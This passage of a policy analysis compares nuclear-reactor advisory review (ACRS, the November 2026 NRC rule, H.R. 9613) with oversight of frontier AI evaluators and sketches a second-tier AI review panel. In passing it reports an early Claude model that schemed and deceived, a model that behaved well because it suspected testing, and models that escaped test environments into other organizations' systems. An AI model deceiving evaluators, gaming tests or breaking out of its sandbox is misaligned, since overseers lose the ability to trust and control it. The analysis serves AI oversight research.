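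Someone must also decide what counts as "unique, novel, and noteworthy." If the members decide after reading the whole application, they can still notice a weak argument in a familiar-looking chapter. If they rely on the staff's description of what is new, they will tend to miss whatever the staff misjudged as routine. The FAA's specialists made this kind of mistake with MCAS.

### The November 2026 rule

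On November 12, 2026, the NRC announced a rule to write the committee's narrower role into the agency's regulations. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a reprint of the announcement, includes supportive statements from Nieh and from Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman. Halnon called the rule "reflective of our mission" to advise on the safety of new reactor technologies. The NRC published the rule on November 17, six days before the executive order's deadline for final rules.

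The NRC issued the rule without a proposed version, as a direct final rule, a procedure for changes an agency expects to be uncontroversial. The public can comment until December 17, and the rule takes effect on February 1, 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections and withdraws it. This was an odd choice because the committee's role had been the most disputed subject at a House meeting on nuclear bills in July.

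Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the rule, describes its main provisions. The rule ends mandatory review of renewals for reactor licenses, early site permits and certified designs, though the Commission can still ask for advice on an unusual renewal. The committee's remit no longer includes offsite emergency planning, physical security, routine radiation protection or siting questions unrelated to safety. The committee also needs the Commission's approval before it starts a generic review of its own. According to Gayed, the rule also cuts back additions to the statute, including the NRC's duty to answer the committee's rulemaking proposals within 90 days.

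The estimated savings, as Gayed reports them, are small for each renewal:

| Change | Hours saved | Money saved |
|---|---|---|
| One license renewal | 87.5 | $23,000 in travel |
| All 85 upcoming renewals | about 7,400 | about $2 million in travel |
| Reviews of the NRC's safety research, held every three years | 73,100 | $16.1 million |

The research figures imply a cost of about $220 an hour, so the time and travel for one renewal come to roughly $42,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about that much in an hour if electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour. The operator's own preparation would add to the cost, but the fees for committee review seem unlikely to affect whether a company renews a license.

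About nine tenths of the hours saved come from the research reviews, which don't concern any particular application. These reviews may be one of the committee's better chances to find a blind spot it shares with the staff, since the NRC's research program helps determine what data both will later rely on.

The case for ending automatic review is stronger for renewals. By then, a reactor has run for decades, and the main question is how its materials will age. The staff use much the same methods to examine that question at each plant. An error in one of those methods could affect most of the 85 renewals, but a single generic study of the method would find it for much less money than reviewing all 85. The rule makes such a study harder to start, because the committee would first need the Commission's approval.

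### H.R. 9613, clause by clause

Congress has been considering a deeper change. A 2024 House bill, *H.R. 9199* (ELR), would have limited which applications the ACRS reviews and removed the cost of its reviews from the fees that companies pay. On July 9, 2026, Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a broader bill, H.R. 9613, the *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

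The bill as introduced would rewrite section 182b so that the committee reviews a license application only "if the Commission specifically requests" it. This would apply to new reactors as well as amendments. The committee's report would still go into the public record, but there would be no report unless the Commission requested a review.

The committee would advise on reactor hazards and safety standards only when specifically asked, instead of having a general duty to do so.

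Committee members could propose a review to the Commission but could not begin one unless the Commission requested it. The bill sets no deadline for an answer, so the Commission could leave a proposal unanswered. The bill also does not require the Commission to explain a refusal, and it has no provision for publishing proposals.

As far as practicable, the committee would concentrate on issues it has not already acted on that are novel, matter for safety, and relate directly to reactor design.

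The committee would still have at most fifteen members, who would need varied technical backgrounds. New members could serve two four-year terms, or more if the Commission found a compelling need. The Commission would choose the chairman, whom the members now elect.

**Timing.** The Commission would have to maintain policies that ensure efficient and timely work by the committee, including its coordination with the staff.

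Term limits could help. A member who has served for twenty years may have worked with the same staff and companies for most of that time, and newcomers bring different assumptions. But the exception that allows a third term weakens members' independence, because a member who wants one would depend on the Commission's goodwill.

The four conditions on the committee's focus would exclude some of its most useful work. When Carlyle Michelson warned about small leaks before the Three Mile Island accident, the reactors were a familiar design and much of the danger lay in how operators would read a gauge. It would have been hard to show that his warning met the conditions for novelty and a direct connection with design.

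The condition about earlier action is a bigger problem. Read strictly, it would discourage the committee from returning to the eight areas in its Kemmerer letter, because it has already acted on them once. It would also have discouraged the committee from revisiting boron dilution when NuScale applied for its more powerful reactor. A committee that supports a permit because it expects to see the unresolved questions again needs to be able to review them later. The phrase "to the extent practicable" allows some follow-up, but members would have to justify work that they now do routinely.

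### From introduction to the House vote

A House subcommittee debated the bill on July 14, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026). Kathy Castor, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that the ACRS should focus on novel and safety-significant issues, but she objected to having it review applications only when the NRC directed it to. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the full committee, thought the draft would "double down" on the administration's attacks on the ACRS but could be fixed with some changes. Harshbarger promised to work on their concerns, and the subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote.

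An amended version of the bill reached the House floor in the week of November 9, according to Newsroom America's *House to Vote on Nuclear Licensing, Small Business Bills* (2026). The House passed it that week under suspension of the rules, a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and that leaders normally reserve for bills with broad support.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* describes the resulting bill quite differently from the July text. According to this summary, the bill gives the ACRS "new flexibility to decline to review issues that do not merit its attention" and asks it to focus on issues that are "noteworthy or novel", a looser condition than novelty alone.

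If the summary is accurate, the House moved the choice of which cases to review from the Commission to the committee. Under the July text, the committee needed a request before it could begin a review. A power to decline makes sense only if cases reach the committee without a request, so its members would decide which to skip. This would meet much of Castor's objection, because officials could no longer avoid scrutiny just by not asking for a review.

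But the summary mentions only the freedom to decline a case, not the freedom to raise one. The rule published in the same month requires the Commission's approval for generic reviews. Unless the bill gives the committee the power to start reviews itself, this requirement would remain after the bill became law. The Senate would also have to pass the bill, and the president sign it, before section 182b changed.

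### The case for reviewing less

Rep. Harshbarger's office's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* sets out the reformers' main argument. Congress made the committee's review compulsory in 1957, when reactors were largely untested and the government had few experts of its own. The NRC has since built up a large technical staff, and the committee repeats some of the staff's work. With many advanced reactors expected, reviewing every application could delay the committee's work on the new technologies that most need its review.

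The concern about the committee's time is well founded. Members work about 100 days a year, and Castor told the July meeting that more than 100 companies were pursuing advanced reactors. If each application took ten days of every member's time, the committee could review only ten a year, with no time for other work. Some developers also plan to build many copies of one reactor in a factory. Once the committee has reviewed the design, a full review for the twentieth site would add little.

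The evidence that the committee causes long delays is weaker. Gayed writes that each committee review added months and dozens of staff briefings, which companies pay for through hourly fees. But at Kemmerer, the full committee issued its letter within seven weeks of the subcommittee's first meeting, while the whole process from application to permit took nearly two years. The staff were still finishing their evaluation when the letter arrived. At Hermes 2, the staff finished their evaluation two days after the committee's letter.

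These dates exclude the time staff spend preparing for meetings, and seven weeks would be a larger share of the 18 months the executive order now allows. But in both cases the committee worked largely alongside the staff. At NuScale, the committee's objections took up several months of 2020 but led to a design change that the staff had not obtained.

Congress could relieve applicants of the cost without reducing review. The 2024 bill's fee provision would have done this by charging the government instead of the companies for the committee's work. This would also be fairer, since the public benefits from the second opinion whether or not the applicant wants one.

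The argument about staff expertise is harder to make now that the NRC has lost so many people. Representative Robert Menendez said in July that more than 400 career staff had left since January 2025, and that safety teams were among the hardest hit. Expertise also only partly prevents accommodation, because an expert can know what is wrong with a test and still accept it.

### The case for letting the committee choose

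Critics of the July bill focused on the committee's power to start its own reviews. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez objected to letting the committee speak only "if the NRC asks them to" (Nuclear News, *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills*, 2026). She cited NuScale's cooling problem and corrosion at Hermes 2 as dangers the committee had found on its own.

Neither example is very good. The corrosion claim has little support. The boron problem in NuScale's reactor was real, but the committee found it during a review that NRC rules required. The case therefore supports compulsory referral and letting members choose their own questions within a referred case. Even under the July bill, the Commission might well have referred a reactor as unusual as NuScale's, and the committee could then have raised the problem.

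Three Mile Island is a better example for the critics. The relevant warning was about plants that were already running, so a pending application would not necessarily have brought it before the committee. The committee could have written to the Commission on its own initiative and didn't, but a committee that must wait for a request is even less likely to pass on such a warning.

The reformers' plan also depends on commissioners who want to hear about problems, since they would be the ones requesting reviews. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court allowed the president to remove the heads of independent agencies. Pallone warned that Democratic support for nuclear bills would disappear if the administration fired or threatened another NRC commissioner. A commissioner who can lose the job over a delayed reactor has less reason to request a review that might delay it. The White House wouldn't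 have to give an improper order, because the commissioner can anticipate what it wants.

Another bill in the same package, H.R. 5549, would end the hearings that the NRC must now hold on reactor permits and licenses even when nobody contests them. People with a direct interest could still demand a hearing, but nobody petitioned against the Kemmerer permit. If Congress had enacted both bills as they stood in July, a similar application could have gone from the staff to approval without a hearing or a committee review.

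### What a before-and-after comparison could show for reactors

It is too early to judge the effect of narrower review. The rule on renewals has not taken effect, section 182b remains in force, and both Kemmerer and Long Mott went to the committee. So far, the main change is that members examine less of each application. Any serious error they miss may not appear until a plant has been running for years.

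Even after a long wait, the cause of any change in the quality of the NRC's safety evaluations would be uncertain. The agency is reviewing new kinds of reactor with fewer experienced staff, under fixed deadlines and capped fees, while it rewrites most of its regulations. If the evaluations get worse, any of these changes could be responsible, and if they get better, it may be because newer applicants have learned from the first ones.

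It would be more useful to compare chapters within a single application. For Long Mott, researchers could count how often the staff asked for a test or analysis and later dropped the request without getting it, and compare the chapters that the committee examined with those it skipped. If staff are more careful when they expect a second review, they should drop fewer requests in the chapters that the committee reads. The committee chose the harder topics, which would distort the result. In future reviews, it would help if members also picked a few routine chapters at random after the staff had finished them.

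### The Kemeny Commission's alternative

Proposals to end compulsory review are much older than the current bills. After the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny. In October 1979 it recommended that the ACRS no longer have to review every license application, though it also wanted the committee to be stronger.

The Kemeny Commission combined this with several new powers for the committee. When the committee chose to review an application, it would have the right to join the licensing hearing as a party, raise any safety issue there, and require a formal response from the agency. It could also start a rulemaking proceeding on a generic safety problem. The commission wanted the committee to have a stronger technical staff for independent analysis, but its members to remain part-time, because full-time federal employment might compromise their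 independence.

The main difference from the July bill is who decides, as this comparison shows.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether the committee reviews a new reactor | Can it take up a matter nobody referred? |
|---|---|---|
| Law and NRC rules before February 2027 | Congress, which requires review | Yes, including generic safety questions |
| NRC rule of November 2026 | Congress, but the committee must keep to novel or noteworthy safety issues | For generic reviews, only with the Commission's approval |
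| H.R. 9613 as introduced | The Commission | No, it can only propose a review |
| Kemeny Commission, 1979 | The committee | Yes, and it can start a rulemaking proceeding |

The Kemeny plan would have addressed the reformers' complaint about routine cases by letting the committee skip the twentieth copy of a factory-built reactor and spend the time on a problem in operating plants. But a timid committee could also have declined difficult cases to avoid conflict. Compulsory review protects the members from pressure to decline such cases, since nobody can blame them for taking a case that the law requires them to take.

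The Kemeny Commission advised reducing compulsory review and giving the committee new powers to compensate. Congress kept compulsory review after 1979, and the NRC adopted only a modest version of the powers, a duty to respond within 90 days. The 2026 rule reduces compulsory review, as the Commission advised, but it also cuts back those powers.

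## Who checks the reviewers of frontier AI models now

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all have government teams that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. None of the three has a panel that must examine the team's conclusions before a developer releases a model, as the ACRS must for a new reactor. The nearest equivalent is an EU panel of 60 experts that the European Commission appointed in June 2026. The panel can warn the regulator about a dangerous model, but the EU's AI Act does not require the regulator to show the panel its staff's findings.

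A second tier also needs something to review, and AI developers, unlike reactor companies, mostly do not submit applications. They choose a release date, and reviewers test what they can before then.

### The first tier in late 2026

| Reviewer | What it examines before release | On whose terms | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (recently renamed) | Hacking, biological and chemical risks | Voluntary agreements with developers | No |
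| US National Security Agency, with other agencies | Hacking ability, using a classified benchmark | A voluntary framework with up to 30 days of access | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against misuse | Voluntary agreements with developers | No |
| EU AI Office | The developer's own report on the model; the office can also demand access | The AI Act and a voluntary code of practice | It approves nothing in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
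| METR and Apollo Research | Ability to act autonomously (METR); deception (Apollo) | Arrangements with each developer | No |

The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's now-preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Any changes developers make in response are voluntary.

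A second American route began with an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Several agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

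The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The group wants federally funded research centers to act as independent assessors. Classification strengthens the objection, because outside experts who don't know the threshold can't tell whether the NSA has set it too high.

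The public knows little about the framework as a whole. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that when the administration finished it in August, a White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The tested companies therefore know more about the rules than the people who might check whether the rules are adequate.

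The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Since its founding as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it has said that it is not a regulator, and it leaves release decisions to developers. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISSI's $10 million.

Only the EU has legal force behind its reviewers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the European Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on August 2, 2026, with 36 people in its evaluation unit. The unit belongs to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice send the office a report on each of their riskiest models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can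 order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though in practice it would usually do so after release.

METR, an American nonprofit, and Apollo Research, based in London, have no official powers. A developer invites them to test a model and decides what access they get. Their influence comes mainly from what they publish and what the developer reports about their work in its system card, the document that describes a model's testing.

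The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need. Such requirements can keep out unqualified or dependent evaluators, but they do not provide a second opinion on a qualified evaluator's conclusions.

### When developers and reviewers negotiate the terms

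METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest public example of a developer's control over wording. In a note on independence, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post because the company had shared sensitive information. METR said its other published reports had not required such approval. In return, METR got unusually good access, including to the model's written reasoning, which can reveal whether a model is behaving well only because it suspects it is being tested.

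METR gave OpenAI a right of approval in exchange for access, and both sides had respectable reasons for the arrangement. METR did not report that OpenAI had changed any conclusion, so this is not evidence that METR accommodated OpenAI. But the arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity to influence the conclusions that a reactor developer doesn't have with an ACRS letter, and readers know about it only because METR told them.

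Time is a more common limit. METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in the three weeks before their release in April 2025, and warned that it had worked quickly and with limited information. According to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received early versions of the model on January 24 and 26, 2026, less than two weeks before its release. The model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

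Apollo declined to give an opinion rather than endorse a weak test, which is close to the opposite of accommodation. Anthropic was free to release the model anyway, and did. If NRC staff had declined to give an opinion on a reactor, the applicant would have had to wait.

In 2025, the evaluator Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version inside or outside the company, because it schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic published the advice in its system card, explained that the version had a fault that the company later largely fixed, and decided for itself that the fix was good enough.

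Close cooperation can make a model safer, too. In July 2025 the American center found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, they could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. A reviewer that worked less closely with OpenAI might not have had the access to find them.

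The government's general terms have also changed. A May draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows 30. Industry pressure may have shortened the period, but the dispute was over a policy for all developers, so it is not evidence that any reviewer was lenient toward a particular model. Nor are the changes to the center's earlier agreements with developers. NIST says these were "renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, but does not say which terms changed.

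### The EU's scientific panel

The panel's legal purpose is mostly to help the first tier. Under the regulation that established it, published on EUR-Lex, the panel supports enforcement of the AI Act and advises the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists technical auditing and frontier AI among the members' fields. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

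Panel members serve renewable two-year terms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* says each country in the EU and the European Free Trade Association must have between one and three members, and at least 80% of members must come from those countries. On a panel of 60, that leaves at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere, including the United States and Britain, where many people with experience of testing frontier models work. The quotas may make the panel's advice easier for governments to accept, but they narrow the choice of members.

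Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. This should exclude the direct financial ties that Pham-Kanter found to matter most on FDA committees. The rule does not by itself exclude someone who left a developer the month before their term or who hopes to join one afterwards.

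Article 90 of the AI Act gives the panel its strongest power, the "qualified alert". The panel can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which would put extra safety duties on the developer. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then demand documents, evaluate the model or order changes.

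Under Article 90, the Commission "may" act on an alert from the panel, so it is free to do nothing. The article sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to answer the panel in writing. The ACRS has no general right to a reply either, but its letters are public, while Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert.

No alert appears to be public as of early December 2026. The panel is six months old and first met in person on November 23, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but the Commission can do that without an alert.

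The bigger limitation is that the EU panel's alerts concern AI models, not the AI Office's reasoning about them, whereas the ACRS reviews the staff's own evaluation. If the AI Office accepted a developer's weak test for biological risk, the panel would catch the mistake only if it suspected the model on other grounds or happened to see the test while advising the office.

Under Article 91, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer if it shows that it needs the information for its work. This is more power than FDA committees have, but the Commission decides whether to make the request. An AI Office that had accommodated a developer could therefore influence whether the panel saw the relevant evidence.

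The panel could also become part of the first tier. It helps the office develop methods for evaluating models, and Article 92 lets the Commission appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, since the evaluation unit has 36 staff, but members who helped design a test could not review it independently.

### Auditors, boards and outside readers

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord with four layers of checks for each company (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure the company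 fixes the problems.

The fourth layer somewhat resembles a second tier, because directors who did not negotiate with the auditor would read its findings and could notice if it had agreed to a narrow scope. But they answer to the company whose product is under review, and a favorable audit is convenient for them. The accord also creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

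By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. These were failures in how the companies ran their evaluations, and they give the auditors plenty to examine. A reviewer who reads only the test results would probably miss such a failure, since the scores could look normal.

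European rules divide responsibility in a similar way. Under the code of practice, companies assign four jobs within their own systems of control: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties and relates them to practice in other safety-critical industries. Under the code, companies should also give the people in these jobs enough money, staff, information and computing power.

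Some boards have authority over releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to hold back a model until it deals with a safety concern, which no government reviewer in the United States can do. Delaware's attorney general made that power one of the conditions for accepting OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The committee could in principle act on an outside evaluator's warning that managers had dismissed, but outsiders can't tell how often it disagrees with managers because it doesn't publish its reviews of individual models.

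Developers have also begun to invite outsiders to review their written arguments. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, together with METR's review of it. METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, and criticized parts of the evidence and reasoning. Publishing such criticism is valuable even when the reviewer accepts the conclusion, because later readers can see which parts of the argument to distrust. However, the report mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, which had been on sale since May, so METR's review could not have delayed the model's release.

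OpenAI arranged an earlier review of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone can download and modify these two models, so OpenAI can't recall them. It asked outside experts, including METR, to critique how it had estimated the worst harm a malicious user could do with a modified version. The model card lists recommendations that OpenAI adopted and others that it did not, with reasons. OpenAI had no duty to respond, but its response was fuller than some that the NRC's staff have given the ACRS.

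In both cases the outside experts still did first-tier work. They examined the developer's safety case, as NRC staff examine an application, and no one then reviewed their work. The table compares three of these arrangements by the same powers used earlier to compare the American panels.

| Power | EU scientific panel | Board committee under the White House accord | METR's 2025 review for Anthropic |
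|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the cases | The panel can issue alerts on its own; no model must go to it | The company, within the accord's broad terms | Anthropic |
| Who chooses the members | The Commission, with national quotas | The company | Anthropic chose METR |
| Where the information comes from | The AI Office, the panel's own research, and developers if the Commission agrees to ask them | The company's teams and its auditors | Anthropic |
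| Whether the advice is public | Article 90 does not require it | The accord's four layers provide for reports to the committee | Yes |
| Whether anyone must answer | Article 90 does not require a reply | The committee must ensure that the company fixes problems | No |

Of the three, only the EU panel can take up a model against the developer's wishes. METR's review was more public than either official arrangement guarantees.

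### Who oversees the American and British institutes

CAISSI has been supervised from above, which is different from independent review. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

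Supporters think the move could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, although the former officials did not describe any finding that had changed. If officials did soften a finding, it would resemble the drug cases in which senior officials overruled their reviewers. But the FDA's published files record dissents, while the center has stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped.

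The center also lacks stable leadership. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. Reviewers who doubt a developer's test need a manager's support for difficult requests, which temporary leaders may find harder to give.

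NIST has a statutory group of outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which reviews the institute's general policy, organization, budget and programs. It does not hear disputes about particular models. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. These reports could reveal dangers that the center's tests missed, but only after those dangers had caused trouble. The task force also belongs to the same administration as the reviewers.

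Britain's AI Security Institute answers to ministers. Parliamentary committees can question its leaders, and the National Audit Office can examine its spending. In 2023, the taskforce that became the institute had an external board, whose members included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to advise on its direction. None of these bodies routinely reviews the institute's findings on a model before release. Developers can ignore those findings, so ministers have had less reason to create a formal check on them than on a regulator's decisions.

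### What the 2026 bills and state laws provide

Congress has considered several ways to strengthen the first tier. As introduced on July 23, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

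*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares a revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three has become law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act would change the position of reviewers most, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Staff would have to reach a conclusion that a second tier could examine, and a company would have much more to gain from persuading the staff. The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would see far more than visiting testers do, but working beside the developer's engineers every day could make them more accommodating.

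The provisions that sponsors and reporters have described all put duties on developers or give powers to the new regulator. None would send the regulator's conclusions to an independent panel. These descriptions are weaker evidence than the full text of the bills, because a short summary can easily leave out an advisory committee. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would require an independent audit of a developer, but the auditor would examine the company, not the agency.

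The two main state laws don't create such a panel either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, say how far they used outside evaluators, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office collects this information but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so it produces few conclusions of the kind the ACRS reviews. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, mainly to set thresholds and approve guidance.

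New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, goes somewhat further by creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them each year. Outsiders could check these reports once the law takes effect in 2027, but the act doesn't appoint anyone to do so, and a developer can release a model without waiting for a report.

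## Designing a second tier for AI review teams

Researchers have published several proposals for outside checks on AI developers' safety claims. Most would strengthen the first tier of review by giving assessors better access or more independence, and a few would also have someone check the assessors.

### Proposals for checking the assessors

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to proposing a second tier. It argues that if regulators base decisions on developers' safety cases, the reviewing body will need checks, "such as an appeals process or regular auditing of the review body", but it doesn't develop the idea further. It also suggests that a third party could write a "risk case", arguing that the system is unsafe, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case.

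Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, take their model from accounting, where a US board, the PCAOB, inspects the firms that audit public companies. They propose a similar board for AI, which could discipline auditors and make companies change them periodically. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call their version an "auditor of auditors". It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

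Other proposals concern the first tier. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an outside party check whether a company follows its own safety rules. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that evaluators work inside the developer's offices with access like an employee's. They recognize that working there for a long time could weaken the evaluators' independence, and suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings. This review would be a small second tier within the evaluator's own organization.

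None of these proposals describes a standing panel that reads a government team's draft findings before a model's release, as the ACRS reads the NRC staff's draft evaluation. The design below is new and untested. It combines parts of these proposals with lessons from second-tier review of reactors, drugs and aircraft. It assumes a government team like the American or British one, which tests models by agreement with developers. The panel would have about twelve part-time experts, supported by three technical staff, and would advise but could not block a release.

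### Which models go to the panel

Twelve part-time experts could not review every new version of every model, so mandatory referral needs triggers. A statute, or until there is one the team's agreement with the developer, could send a review to the panel in any of these circumstances:

- The developer or the team expects the model to cross a danger threshold for the first time.
- The team drops or weakens a test that it had asked for.
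- A reviewer on the team objects to the findings in writing.
- The review comes up in a random draw, held after the team has finished.

The drug cases are the best argument for fixed triggers. The FDA convened no committee on the 2024 expansion of Elevidys, although its own reviewers objected. The second and third triggers would catch such cases, and they resemble those that the health department's inspector general proposed and the FDA rejected. Voluntary AI reviews have the same weakness. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may be more willing to commission a review when they expect a favorable result.

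The first trigger depends on an honest and accurate description of what is new, which the FAA did not get from Boeing on MCAS. The panel's own staff should therefore read every evaluation plan and decide whether a trigger applies.

The panel also needs the power to start its own reviews, because some dangers aren't specific to one release. Before Three Mile Island, Carlyle Michelson warned about plants that were already running. The AI equivalent might be a flaw in a test that every team uses. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for example, the main disagreement was over whether Claude Opus 4.6 had behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognized them as tests. That doubt applies to many models, and a panel that waited for referrals would have to raise it again with each one.

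Three members' votes should be enough to open such a review. The ACRS never wrote to the Commission about Michelson's concern, so the panel should also keep a public list of the concerns its members raise, including those it decides not to pursue.

### Who appoints and removes the members

The FDA chooses temporary members for each committee meeting, and changing one or two members could have reversed the votes on eteplirsen and Elevidys. On an AI panel, outside specialists should therefore advise without voting. Voting members would serve a single four-year term, so that nobody has to please the government to be reappointed, and three seats would fall vacant each year. The ACRS has had no term limits, according to a 2024 Federal Register notice, which also lists the ability to work collegially among the selection criteria. An agency could use that criterion to pass over people who object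 often.

Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members of their oversight board, to reduce the risk of capture by one government. The aviation record supports spreading this power, since the FAA's rulemaking committee lost all its members in August 2025. If Britain and the United States each filled half the seats on a joint panel, neither could remove all the members alone.

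The statute should allow advisers to be removed only for misconduct or an undisclosed conflict of interest, with published reasons. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, American courts might not enforce that limit. Advisers have a better case for protection than agency heads because they only give advice, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

### What the panel can see

The MAX board learned most from its own simulator tests, except where the simulator did not match the real airplane. An AI panel would also need to run some tests itself, on a version close to the one the developer will release. It could use the government team's access to avoid a second negotiation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given outsiders access to their most capable internal models, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

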